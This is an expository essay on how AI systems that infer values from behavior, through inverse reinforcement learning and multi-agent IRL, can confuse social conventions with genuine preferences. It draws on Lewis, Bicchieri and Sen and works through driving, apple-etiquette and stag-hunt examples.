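# Mistaking conventions for preferences when AI learns values from social behavior

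## Conventions, norms, preferences and learning from behavior

Nearly all drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain, but this is almost no evidence of which side they prefer. An American driver who preferred the left would still keep right because oncoming drivers do. Driving on the right is a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and a different regularity could have served instead. Greetings, plug shapes and the side of the plate where the fork goes are conventions too.

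Designers can rarely write down everything they want an AI system to pursue, so researchers have built systems that infer it from human behavior. Such a system can mistake a local convention for an underlying preference, meaning something people want for its own sake, regardless of what they expect others to do. For example, it might conclude that Americans prefer the right-hand side of the road, when they drive there because they expect other drivers to do the same. It can also make the opposite mistake and treat something people do care about, such as how they bury their dead, as only a convention.

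### The coordination game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model the drivers' situation. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each picks a side. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0.

| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
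|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. In a coordination game like this one, each person does best by matching what the others do, and more than one way of matching is stable. The stable cells are equilibria, patterns of behavior in which no one gains by being the only one to change. Here, a driver who alone switches sides drops from 1 to 0. Matching can also mean doing different things that fit together. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on personal habits, gives the example of dancing partners, who coordinate when one steps forward and the other steps back.

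The two sides have equal payoffs in the table, but equilibria need not be equally good. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis considers two people who want to meet and can go to any of three places. Meeting at their favorite is worth 1.5 to each of them, at their second choice 1.2, and at their least favorite 1. Suppose they have got into the habit of meeting at their least favorite. Neither gains by going to the favorite alone, which is worth only 0.5, so they could keep meeting at their least favorite for years. An observer would see the same behavior if they loved the place.

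### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis's book brought this kind of game into the philosophy of convention, and his account remains the starting point for most later ones. In this account, drivers expect each other to keep right because they have passed safely on the right many times. That expectation gives each driver a reason to keep right, and doing so adds another precedent. The drivers don't need to have agreed to this. The pattern persists because each driver wants to keep right if the others do. This is a conditional preference, a preference for an action that holds only if others act (or approve) in a certain way.

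The full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in its 2024 revision, has five conditions. Applied to American drivers, they come to this:

1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects all the others to keep right.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of lanes in about the same way.
4. If all drivers but one keep right, everyone wants that last driver to keep right as well.
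5. If all drivers but one kept left, everyone would want that last driver to keep left.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis eventually replaced "everyone" with "almost everyone" to allow for exceptions.

The fourth condition excludes some equilibria. Lewis imagines a social circle whose members all dress alike, but some nasty members would love to see an enemy turn up in the wrong clothes so that they could sneer. No one gains by changing his own clothes, so the pattern is an equilibrium. Lewis denies that it is a convention because some members do not want everyone to conform.

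The fifth condition, that an alternative was available, matters most for inferring values from behavior. People everywhere eat and sleep, but these regularities are not conventions because no other regularity could replace them. The alternative can be slightly worse. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller would call back. A rule that the older party should call back would have been a little less convenient but would still have worked. A regularity enforced by penalties can still be a convention. American police punish people who drive on the left, but Lewis remarks that he would drive on the left, "highway patrol or no highway patrol", if he expected the others to do so.

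Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this definition, and two of the disputes bear on what a machine could learn. Tyler Burge describes an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still conventional, although none of them could say so. If Burge is right, people asked whether they are following a convention will sometimes sincerely give the wrong answer. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for instance on how likely a given solution was to emerge. O'Connor concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". On that view, a learner would do better to estimate how arbitrary a practice is than to classify it as either conventional or not.

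A roadside camera can record only the first of Lewis's five conditions. The other four concern what drivers expect and what they would want if others behaved differently, and in a country where everyone keeps right, the camera never records a case where everyone keeps left.

### Social norms, habits and tastes

People often come to feel that they ought to follow a convention. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms because people will reproach or distrust someone they see breaking a convention against his own interest and theirs. Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from norms by the kind of expectation each needs. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs that a large enough part of the group follows the rule. *Normative expectations* are beliefs that a large enough part of the group thinks one ought to follow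 the rule, and may back that view with sanctions, which are any responses that reward compliance or punish violation, from a raised eyebrow to exclusion.

Bicchieri says a social norm exists where people prefer to follow a rule if they hold both empirical and normative expectations. A convention requires only empirical expectations. Her earlier, more formal definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, also requires people to know that the rule exists and which situations it covers. Under that definition, some people may comply because they find others' expectations legitimate, while others comply only because they might face sanctions.

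| | Everyday example | What the choice depends on | If the others stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Keeping to the right | Expecting others to do it | She would stop too |
| Social norm | Cutting a shared cake into equal slices | Expecting others to do it and to think she ought to | She might take the bigger slice |
| Shared habit | Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter | Her own reasons, such as keeping warm | She would carry on |
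| Shared taste | Eating strawberries in June | Liking strawberries | She would carry on |

People keep both their habits and their tastes even if others stop sharing them. The two differ in what the person wants. She wears the coat to keep warm and will leave it at home in a mild December, but she wants the strawberries for their own sake.

Norms, unlike conventions, deal with conflicts of interest. Drivers have no conflict over which lane to use, but the person cutting a cake has a reason to cheat. Bicchieri models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Without a norm, a player's best of the four outcomes is to defect while the other cooperates. When people have a norm of cooperation and expect one another to follow it, that outcome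 drops to third best, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. The norm changes what people prefer to do in that situation without giving them a general wish to cooperate. Bicchieri explicitly distinguishes a conditional preference for conforming to a norm from a preference for what the norm stands for. A norm can even persist when nobody supports it. If everyone dislikes a rule but mistakes other people's obedience for approval, they all keep quiet and the rule continues. Psychologists call this state pluralistic ignorance.

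Behavior can hide a norm as well as misrepresent one. *The Rules We Live By* retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who took pains to avoid one another's help. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and be owed a favor. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity among them, even though they worked at night because of the norm of reciprocity.

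The same act can also belong to different rows of the table for different people. Most people follow a dress code because others do. Bicchieri notes that for a very religious man, a skullcap may stand for a pact with God, and he would wear it even if nobody else did. Classifying his skullcap as a dress code would treat something he cares about deeply as mere custom.

Even the border between habit and convention is less firm than the table suggests. *Convention for One* argues that people coordinate with their own future selves, often by arbitrary rules. Ryan, an invented character, keeps chickens in a coop with two doors. Using the same door all winter keeps the snow trampled and the walk easy, and he happens to settle on the front. Some of the note's cases are, as it admits, at the edge of the concept, but they show that arbitrary patterns can arise in one person's life alone, which matters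 for the method that follows.

### Inferring a reward function from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which describes the agent's goal numerically, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is easy to state for chess, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but no one knows how to state it for cleaning a table. IRL instead infers the reward function from behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL methods, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, and a closely related tradition in economics.

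The procedure starts from a record of choices: in this situation the person did this, in that situation she did that. The researcher then assumes that she was trying, with fair success, to get as much reward as possible over time. "Fair success" needs a precise meaning, because real people in the same situation do not always choose alike. The usual answer is logit choice, a model in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

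$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the total value of the action, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, and σ measures the noise. With two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in their values divided by σ. If one option is better by exactly σ, the person chooses it about 73 percent of the time. As σ shrinks toward zero, she becomes nearly certain to take the best option, and as σ grows, her choices become close to random. Economists usually attribute the noise to factors that the person can see and the observer cannot, while IRL researchers tend to build it into the choice rule itself, but both use the same formula.

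The computer then searches for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, and returns it as an estimate of what the person wants. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Unlike a plain copy of the behavior, a reward function can guide action in situations the record does not cover, but those are also the situations where a misread convention would do harm.

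Many reward functions fit the same behavior, even for one person acting alone. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behavior optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behavior is optimal. And two quite different rewards can both make the observed behavior optimal. Logit choice helps a little with the first problem, because in a one-off choice a constant reward predicts that each option is equally likely, so uneven choices rule it out. It does not solve the other two. For example, doubling every value and the noise scale σ leaves each choice probability unchanged.

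In the example of Ryan's chickens, a whole winter of footprints fits both a reward function that favors the front door and one that favors an easy walk and is indifferent between doors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such ambiguity is often harmless, because all the candidate rewards may lead to the same result in the use at hand. While the snow lay, a robot carrying Ryan's feed would go to the front door under either reward function. After a thaw the ambiguity would matter, because the robot would still go there only under the first.

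Researchers have commonly responded by adding assumptions until the data fit only one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead works out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, and notes that combining different kinds can remove some of the ambiguity. Added assumptions help only as far as they fit the case, and the assumption that a person's choices reflect her own wants fits badly when those choices depend on what she expects of everyone else.

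There are four main views about what to do. The first is that the learner should model the interaction as a game, including everyone's payoffs and expectations, so that it can attribute a driver's choice of lane to the other drivers. The second is that it should infer a group's shared norms as a separate cause of behavior, alongside what each member wants. The third is that AI systems should aim to learn the norms themselves instead of preferences. The fourth is that people come to value the conventions they live by, so an AI system should treat an established convention as something the people who follow it want.

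## How a learner turns a convention into a preference

Suppose a roadside camera in an American town shows that 99 percent of drivers keep right, and a learner has to work out from this what the drivers want. A driver gains an amount *m* from being on the same side as the others, because she avoids a collision. She may also gain an amount *b* from keeping right because she likes that side. Keeping right is a pure convention if *b* = 0 and a pure taste if *m* = 0.

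Let *q* be the share of other drivers who keep right. If she keeps right, she matches an oncoming driver with probability *q*, so keeping right is worth *mq* + *b* to her. Keeping left is worth *m*(1 − *q*). Right is therefore better by *m*(2*q* − 1) + *b*. Under logit choice, with the noise scale σ as the unit of value, that difference equals the log-odds that she keeps right. If all drivers are alike and the town's habits have settled, the share who choose right is again *q*, which gives

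$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = m(2q-1) + b$$

With *q* = 0.99, the left side of the equation is 4.595, which gives 4.595 = 0.98*m* + *b*. This is one equation with two unknowns, so pure taste (*b* = 4.595, *m* = 0), pure convention (*b* = 0, *m* = 4.69) and every mixture on the line between them fit the camera's figure equally well. Negative values of *b* can fit too. With *m* = 6 and *b* = −1.28, the drivers would rather keep left and keep right only because the others do, so the footage does not show even which side they prefer.

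An IRL system built to study one person at a time has no *m*. It describes the situation in terms of the road, the car and perhaps the weather, and attaches reward to what the driver does there. Because the description omits the other drivers, the system has to assign the whole 4.595 to *b*. The resulting model fits perfectly, and more footage, even of a million drivers, would only make the estimate of 4.595 more precise without exposing the error.

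Adding *m* to the model is not enough if the footage still comes from one town. The computer then has to pick a point on the line, and a common way to break such ties is to prefer small coefficients. Minimizing *m*² + *b*² gives *m* = 2.30 and *b* = 2.34. The tie-breaking rule produced this nearly even split, and another rule would have produced a different one, so the result is not evidence that drivers keep right about half from taste and half from convention.

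### What the error costs

The candidate models make the same predictions about drivers in the town where the camera is, but different predictions about drivers elsewhere and about how much the town's drivers would lose if they all switched to driving on the left.

| Value of matching (*m*) | Liking for the right (*b*) | Share keeping right at home | Share keeping right among left-side drivers | Average loss per driver if the town switches sides |
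|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.595 | 99% | 99% | 4.50 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 99% | 66% | 2.58 |
| 4.69 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 6 | −1.28 | 99% | 0.1% | −1.26 (a gain) |

The fourth column places one of these drivers in a town where only 1 percent of the others keep right. The taste model predicts that she will keep right there 99 percent of the time, and the convention model predicts 1 percent. The compromise that the tie-breaking rule picked predicts 52 percent.

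Acting on the taste model would be worse than making a wrong forecast with it. Because *m* is zero in that model, it assigns no value to matching the side other drivers keep to. An assistant steering for an American visitor in Britain would drive on the right, treating that as what she wants. Anyone building a real car would add a rule against collisions, but nobody writes such rules for forms of address or the length of a handshake, so a learner could carry a misread convention of that kind into a new country without anyone noticing.

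The last column concerns welfare. Suppose a government switches everyone to driving on the left, and the same 1 percent of drivers use the wrong side afterwards. Drivers match one another as often as before, so under the convention model they lose nothing except the one-off trouble of switching. Under the taste model, each driver loses 4.5 units on average, nearly all the value the model assigns to her choice of side. A planner who relied on the taste model would therefore oppose a change that does drivers no lasting harm.

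Sometimes changing a convention would benefit the people who follow it. Lewis's two friends are stuck in the habit of meeting at their least favorite place, and each would gain 0.5 per meeting if they moved together to their favorite. An assistant that mistook the habit for a preference would keep booking their least favorite place until they stopped it.

### Adding a second town

Finding both unknowns requires a second equation, which can come from a town with the opposite habit. If only 1 percent of drivers keep right there, then −4.595 = −0.98*m* + *b*. Adding this to the first town's equation gives 2*b* = 0, so *b* = 0, *m* = 4.69, and keeping right is pure convention.

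Now suppose that 5 percent keep right in the second town. (On a road that would be a frightening number, though on a sidewalk nobody would notice.) The left side of the equation is then ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944, and the two towns give

$$4.595 = 0.98m + b \qquad\qquad -2.944 = -0.90m + b$$

Subtracting one from the other gives 7.540 = 1.88*m*, so *m* ≈ 4.01 and *b* ≈ 0.66. Keeping right now comes out as mostly convention, with some taste mixed in. The evidence for taste is that five times as many people defy the majority to keep right in one town as defy it to keep left in the other. On a road where the others were evenly split, these people would keep right about two times in three.

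Two towns with the same *m* and *b* can behave in opposite ways. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) model choices between two options when each person's payoff depends on what others choose. The model has several equilibria once the social part of the payoff passes a threshold, which they use to explain large differences in behavior between groups. In the driving equation with *b* = 0, the threshold is *m* = 2. Below it, the only solution is an even split. At *m* = 4.69 there are three solutions, at 99, 50 and 1 percent, and the middle one is unstable because a slight majority for either side makes that side more attractive to everyone. So when two groups behave differently, that is only weak evidence that their tastes differ.

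The calculation assumes that both towns share the same *m* and *b*, and the same amount of noise. Without that assumption there are two equations and four unknowns, and the footage would also fit if *m* = 0 in both towns and people in one strongly preferred the right (*b* = 4.595) while people in the other strongly preferred the left (*b* = −4.595). That explanation is absurd for driving, since nobody believes that a fondness for the left lane stops at a border, but a similar one is plausible for food. One region may eat rye bread and another rice because people in each like what they eat, and a learner that assumed shared tastes would wrongly attribute the difference to convention. The assumption would also fail if people came to like whichever side of the road they grew up driving on.

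### The last apple

A driver keeps right because other people do. What a person wants can also seem to depend on which other options are available, and a learner can then mistake a convention for a preference even when it observes only one person in one town. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) gives the example of a dinner guest offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She would enjoy the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

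Suppose an observer tries to explain the guest's choices by a ranking of the options. When she can take one apple or nothing, she takes nothing, so taking nothing must rank above taking that apple. When a second apple lies next to it, she takes the first, so taking that apple must rank above taking nothing, and no ranking can satisfy both requirements. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) lists the standard conditions of consistent choice that the guest breaks. One, which Sen had formulated, requires that an option chosen from a long menu also be chosen from any shorter menu that still contains it. Another, the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids choosing an apple over nothing on one occasion and nothing over the same apple on another.

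A logit learner would still fit such data, treating the contradiction as noise. Suppose the guest follows her etiquette 99 times in 100, and the learner sees equal numbers of one-apple and two-apple dinners. If the learner gives every apple one fixed value, the best-fitting value is 0.35 *below* that of having nothing. The fitted model predicts that she takes an apple at 41 percent of the one-apple dinners and 59 percent of the two-apple dinners, when the true figures are 1 and 99 percent. The model therefore describes a guest who slightly dislikes apples and chooses almost at random. If the learner saw only one-apple dinners, the fitted value would be −4.595, which would imply that she strongly dislikes apples even though she likes them.

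A finer description of the options removes the problem. "Taking an apple" covers two different acts, taking the last apple and taking one while leaving another. Suppose she ranks the three options like this:

1. taking an apple and leaving another
2. taking nothing
3. taking the last apple

Suppose a learner infers that a dinner guest most prefers to take an apple when another remains, then to take nothing, and least prefers to take the last apple. At a one-apple dinner, only the lower two options are available, and she takes nothing. At a two-apple dinner, the top option is available, and she takes it, so one fixed ranking explains both choices.

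Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that all of Sen's inconsistencies disappear in this way, including the similar case of someone who always picks the second-largest slice of cake. He adds that the description should include the facts a person needs to apply her rule but not the rule itself, so "the last apple" is allowed and "the rude apple" is not. This restriction suits machine learning well, because a camera can record how many apples are left but not whether taking one is rude.

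Bossert and Suzumura instead leave the options as they were and represent the norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that may not be taken from it. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. Her choice must then be the best option the norm permits, and ranking apples above nothing explains her choices at both dinners. For someone trying to learn what the guest wants, this has an advantage over the finer description because it separates her liking for apples, which appears in the ranking, from her manners, which appear in the list.

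This approach requires someone to supply the list of choices the norm forbids. Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given and put almost no restrictions on it. If a learner were free to invent the list as well as the ranking, it could explain any behavior by forbidding everything the person did not choose. A simple formula for the norm can't replace the list. Bossert and Suzumura criticize an earlier proposal that a polite person takes her second choice whenever she has a single favorite. If the basket holds one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange, even if everyone else at the table prefers oranges. Politeness depends on what the others may want, which her own ranking does not include.

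A reversal does not always point to a norm. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks the same conditions as the apple case, but here the reversal happens because the offer of cocaine is information that changes the guest's opinion of the host. A learner that attributed every such reversal to etiquette would mistake some responses to new information for norms.

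### The revealed-preference reply

Sen concluded that no one can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as objectives, values or norms. This challenged revealed preference theory, the attempt in economics to base preferences on choices alone. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 to free economics of utility, which was widely thought impossible to measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how the program ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists now use those functions to predict what people will choose in situations nobody has yet observed. IRL researchers do much the same with reward functions, so the dispute over Sen's criticism also concerns their method.

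Defenders of revealed preference theory can reply that the American driver prefers to keep right where others keep right and to keep left where others keep left. On this view, once the options include what others do, following a convention is a preference like any other, and a learner that records it has made no mistake. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines a modern version of this reply, which holds that Sen's arguments do not damage the theory because it never ruled out motives behind choices.

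One objection is that the driver responds to what she *believes* others will do. In Beck's example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Similarly, a jet-lagged American who pulls out on the right in London has probably forgotten where she is. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory must refer to the mind here, but only in describing the options. The option becomes "keeping right when she expects others to keep right", and the preference is still a pattern in her choices. Beck disagrees, arguing that preferences cannot simply be patterns of choice if nobody can infer them without knowing the person's beliefs.

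A value learner can leave that philosophical question open, but it must still decide how finely to describe the options. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that someone who takes an apple over a banana may have preferred taking whatever lay on the left, or taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the description includes everything a person might care about, no option ever occurs twice, and a choice gives no evidence about the next one. Economists therefore restrict what they assume people can care about. The one-person learner in the driving example did this too, but it left out the only thing that mattered.

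How well the revealed-preference reply works depends on what the learner is for. If the task is to predict traffic in the same town next week, the reply is right, and even the crude description is good enough, because a model that puts everything into *b* correctly predicts that 99 percent of drivers will drive on the right.

A learner that has to act somewhere new needs the finer description, but that description is not enough. It separates choices made where others keep right from choices made where others keep left, and the American footage contains only the first kind. The learner also needs either observations of the second kind or an assumption that connects them to the choices it has seen. The driving equation makes such an assumption by giving matching the same value *m* on both sides of the road.

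Welfare is even harder to infer, because each driver chooses only her own side of the road and never chooses one for everyone. At one concert, people might stand because those in front of them are standing, while at another everyone sits and anyone who stood up would get shouted at. A learner could watch both audiences, include the others' behavior in its description of each option, and predict each person perfectly, but it still could not tell whether the standing audience would rather everyone sat down. The others' standing might reduce each person's enjoyment by the same amount whether she sat or stood, and that would not change any of her choices. The earlier claim that drivers lose nothing from a switch of sides therefore assumes both that *b* = 0 and that drivers do not mind which side the others use, as long as everyone matches. The second assumption is reasonable for roads but false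 for many social practices, in which people go along with something they wish would stop.

A preference for a finely described option also doesn't show what the person wants for its own sake. Beck discusses an example of Thoma's in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. A table of her revealed preferences would list coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. It would correctly predict her choices on both kinds of day, but not whether she would accept decaffeinated coffee before a meeting. To predict that, the learner has to know that she wants the taste and the calm. The driver's preference for keeping right among right-side drivers likewise comes from wanting to arrive unharmed, and an assistant that knew this could also deal with a one-lane bridge.

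### Dismissing a preference as custom

The same ambiguity can also lead a learner to mistake a real preference for a convention. Suppose 99 percent of families in a town bury their dead because their faith requires it, and would do so even if all their neighbors turned to cremation. In the driving equation, *b* is then 4.595 and *m* is zero. A learner that had come to expect conventions everywhere could fit the same 99 percent with *m* = 4.69 and *b* = 0. If the town ran short of land, that learner would wrongly predict that nearly every family would accept cremation once the others did, and would count no loss. Nearly every family would still want a burial, and a rule that imposed cremation would leave them 4.5 units worse off on average.

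Which mistake does more harm depends on whether the AI system is advising one person or changing a practice for everyone. When one person moves to a place with the opposite habit, the two mistakes do equal harm. A driver with no preference for either side loses 4.595 if her assistant keeps her on the right where others drive on the left, because she no longer matches them. A member of the burial town who moves to a place where people cremate also loses 4.595 if her assistant arranges a cremation for her mother because that is the local custom.

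Changing a whole group's practice is different. Suppose a switch would bring each person a benefit of 0.5, from cheaper cars or saved land, for example. If the planner mistakes a pure convention for a taste, the group keeps the practice and forgoes the 0.5. The opposite mistake, treating a pure taste as a convention, leads the group to switch, and each person gains 0.5 but loses 4.5. A planner who gives a probability *p* to the practice being a taste should make the switch only if 0.5 exceeds 4.5*p*, so *p* must be below about 11 percent. At even odds, the switch would have to bring each person at least 2.25.

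## The view that modelling the game separates the two

A learner that leaves other drivers out of its model can explain why people keep to one side of the road only by a liking for that side. The obvious fix is to model driving as a game that includes the other drivers. In that game, the side people drive on depends on their payoffs and on which stable pattern, or equilibrium, they have settled into. The payoffs include what people gain from matching each other and any liking they have for one side. The learner could record the payoffs as what people want and the equilibrium as a fact about where they live.

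If this works, it corrects the errors described earlier. An assistant that accompanies an American to London keeps the payoffs it learned for her, notices that Londoners are at the other equilibrium, and drives on the left. An assistant to Lewis's two friends can see that meeting at their favorite place is also an equilibrium, and a better one. The approach doesn't treat every shared practice as a convention. If families would bury their dead whatever their neighbors did, burial is the only equilibrium their payoffs allow, and the learner should record it as something they want. The learner can also use Lewis's fifth condition as a test, by checking whether the same payoffs would support a different practice.

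Multi-agent IRL attempts to do this. It assumes that people respond to one another, usually at an equilibrium, and looks for reward functions, one per person, that would make the observed behavior an equilibrium.

### What a single equilibrium reveals

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an observed equilibrium tells such a learner. They describe the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behavior is an equilibrium. Let π*ᵢ* be what player *i* does and π₋*ᵢ* what everyone else does. The rewards are feasible if, for every player *i* and every alternative π′*ᵢ* she might have chosen,

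$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where *Vᵢ* is her total expected reward. In other words, no one would gain by changing alone. The others do the same thing on both sides of the inequality, so the data constrain only what happens when one person departs from the pattern and everyone else keeps to it.

Their example is the stag hunt, a coordination game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. If an observer sees both hunt stag, each hunter must get at least as much from stag as from hare when the other hunts stag. That gives one inequality per hunter, and every other payoff could be any number. The table shows a stag hunt with the payoffs that Freihaut and Ramponi use in a later calculation, followed by their two examples of games that also fit the observation.

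| | Stag hunt | First game that fits | Second game that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **1 hunts stag, 2 hunts hare** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **1 hunts hare, 2 hunts stag** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Both hunt hare** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Stable outcomes** | Both stag, or both hare | Both stag | Both stag, or one of each |

In the real stag hunt, hunting stag is a convention, because hunting hare together would also be stable, though worse. In the first game that fits, each hunter does better with stag whatever the other does. A learner that chose this game would mistake the hunters' convention for a preference, even though it had modeled both hunters and let each respond to the other. In the second game, a hunter is indifferent between stag and hare when the other hunts stag, but does much better with stag when the other hunts hare, so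 one hunter hunting stag alone is also stable.

The American driving footage has the same gap, because it never shows what a driver would do if the others kept left.

Choosing the wrong game can lead to large losses. In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that for any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a game in which agents trained on the chosen reward do very badly by the true one. They measure this by the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the worst case the gap is of the order of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 times the reward at stake in a single step, or roughly everything a player could collect over the whole game.

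Freihaut and Ramponi also consider a stricter definition, under which rewards are feasible only if they support every equilibrium of the original game. For driving, this would mean adding footage of a country where everyone keeps left, like the second town in the earlier calculation. But the learner would have to know all the equilibria, and Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one is intractable in general. Many conventions also have alternatives that nobody has tried, so no footage of them exists.

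### Learning from noisy choices

Their remedy is to assume that people choose noisily. In an entropy-regularized game, each player receives her ordinary reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to σ times the entropy of her choices. Maximizing the sum leads to the logit choice described earlier, with the same σ. When everyone responds to everyone else in this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, or logit equilibrium. The driving equation describes such an equilibrium. Noise helps the learner because each hunter must now allow for the other sometimes going after hare, so how often she hunts stag reflects her payoff when that happens.

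In Freihaut and Ramponi's worked example, one hunter is noisier than the other; in the notation used here, their numbers correspond to σ = 2 and σ = 1. At equilibrium the noisier hunter hunts stag 78 percent of the time and the steadier one 89 percent. Suppose the learner knows these percentages and both noise levels, and assumes that the hunters have the same payoffs. Let *x* be what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and *y* what she gains by choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. Then

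$$0.89x - 0.11y = 2.58 \qquad\qquad 0.78x - 0.22y = 2.14$$

The left side of each equation is a hunter's average advantage from hunting stag, given how often the other hunts it. The right side is her log-odds of choosing stag, multiplied by her noise. The solution is *x* ≈ 3 and *y* ≈ 1, which are the true values. Both are positive, so each hunter wants to hunt whichever animal the other hunts. This rules out the two misleading games, in which *y* is −1 and −9.

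This is the two-town calculation in another form. The learner gets two different equations because one hunter's partner hunts stag 89 percent of the time and the other's does so 78 percent of the time. If the hunters had been equally noisy, the two equations would have been the same, and the learner would have had one equation and two unknowns, as with the footage from a single town.

In simulations of simple games, Freihaut and Ramponi compared rewards learned from logit equilibria with rewards learned from ordinary equilibria. The logit data ruled out spurious new equilibria of the kind in the table, and the rewards learned from it correlated better with the true rewards.

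Even so, the learner can generally recover from noisy choices only what each action is worth to a player on average, given what the others tend to do. In the stag hunt, it finds *x* and *y* but not the four payoffs behind them, so it cannot tell whether a hunter minds the other hunting hare. The audience that stands at a concert posed the same problem. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that rewards can be recovered up to a constant when each player's reward is the sum of one term for her own action and one for the other player's. But under such a reward, a driver would get the same benefit from keeping right whatever the others did. Unless matching has later consequences that the model tracks separately, she has no reason to match, and no convention can arise.

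### Strong conventions have more than one equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi also hold that noise leaves each game with a single equilibrium, so a learner no longer has to work out which one people are at. They set no minimum amount of noise, and the earlier theorem they rely on for uniqueness works with any positive amount. But that theorem is about competitive games, in which roughly one player's gain is another's loss, and networks of such games, whereas conventions arise where people gain together. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends uniqueness beyond the competitive case for a related equilibrium with risk-averse players, but only if the players' risk aversion and noise meet certain conditions.

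The driving game shows why some such condition is necessary. With *b* = 0 and *m* = 4.69, it has three logit equilibria even though every driver chooses noisily. The threshold mentioned earlier, *m* = 2, comes from how steeply the two sides of the driving equation rise with *q*. The left side's slope is always at least 4 and the right side's is 2*m*, so if *m* is 2 or less, the two sides are equal at only one value of *q*, whatever the value of *b*.

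Since *m* is measured in units of noise, *m* = 2 describes very careless drivers, who would each take the left 12 percent of the time even if everyone else kept right. This much noise leaves only one equilibrium, and when *b* = 0 that equilibrium is an even split between left and right, so the drivers have no convention.

So a learner that considers only games with one equilibrium has ruled out pure conventions before seeing any data. Suppose it sees 99 percent of drivers keeping right. Many combinations of *m* and *b* fit that figure, but those with a single equilibrium all have *b* above about 0.90. A driver with *b* = 0.90 would keep right 71 percent of the time if other drivers were evenly split between the two sides. The learner would have to infer that drivers prefer the right-hand side, which is the mistake that modeling the game was supposed to prevent.

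The stag hunt behaves the same way. At Freihaut and Ramponi's noise levels, it has one logit equilibrium. If both hunters' noise fell to 0.25, it would have a second stable one, in which each hunts stag only about 3 percent of the time.

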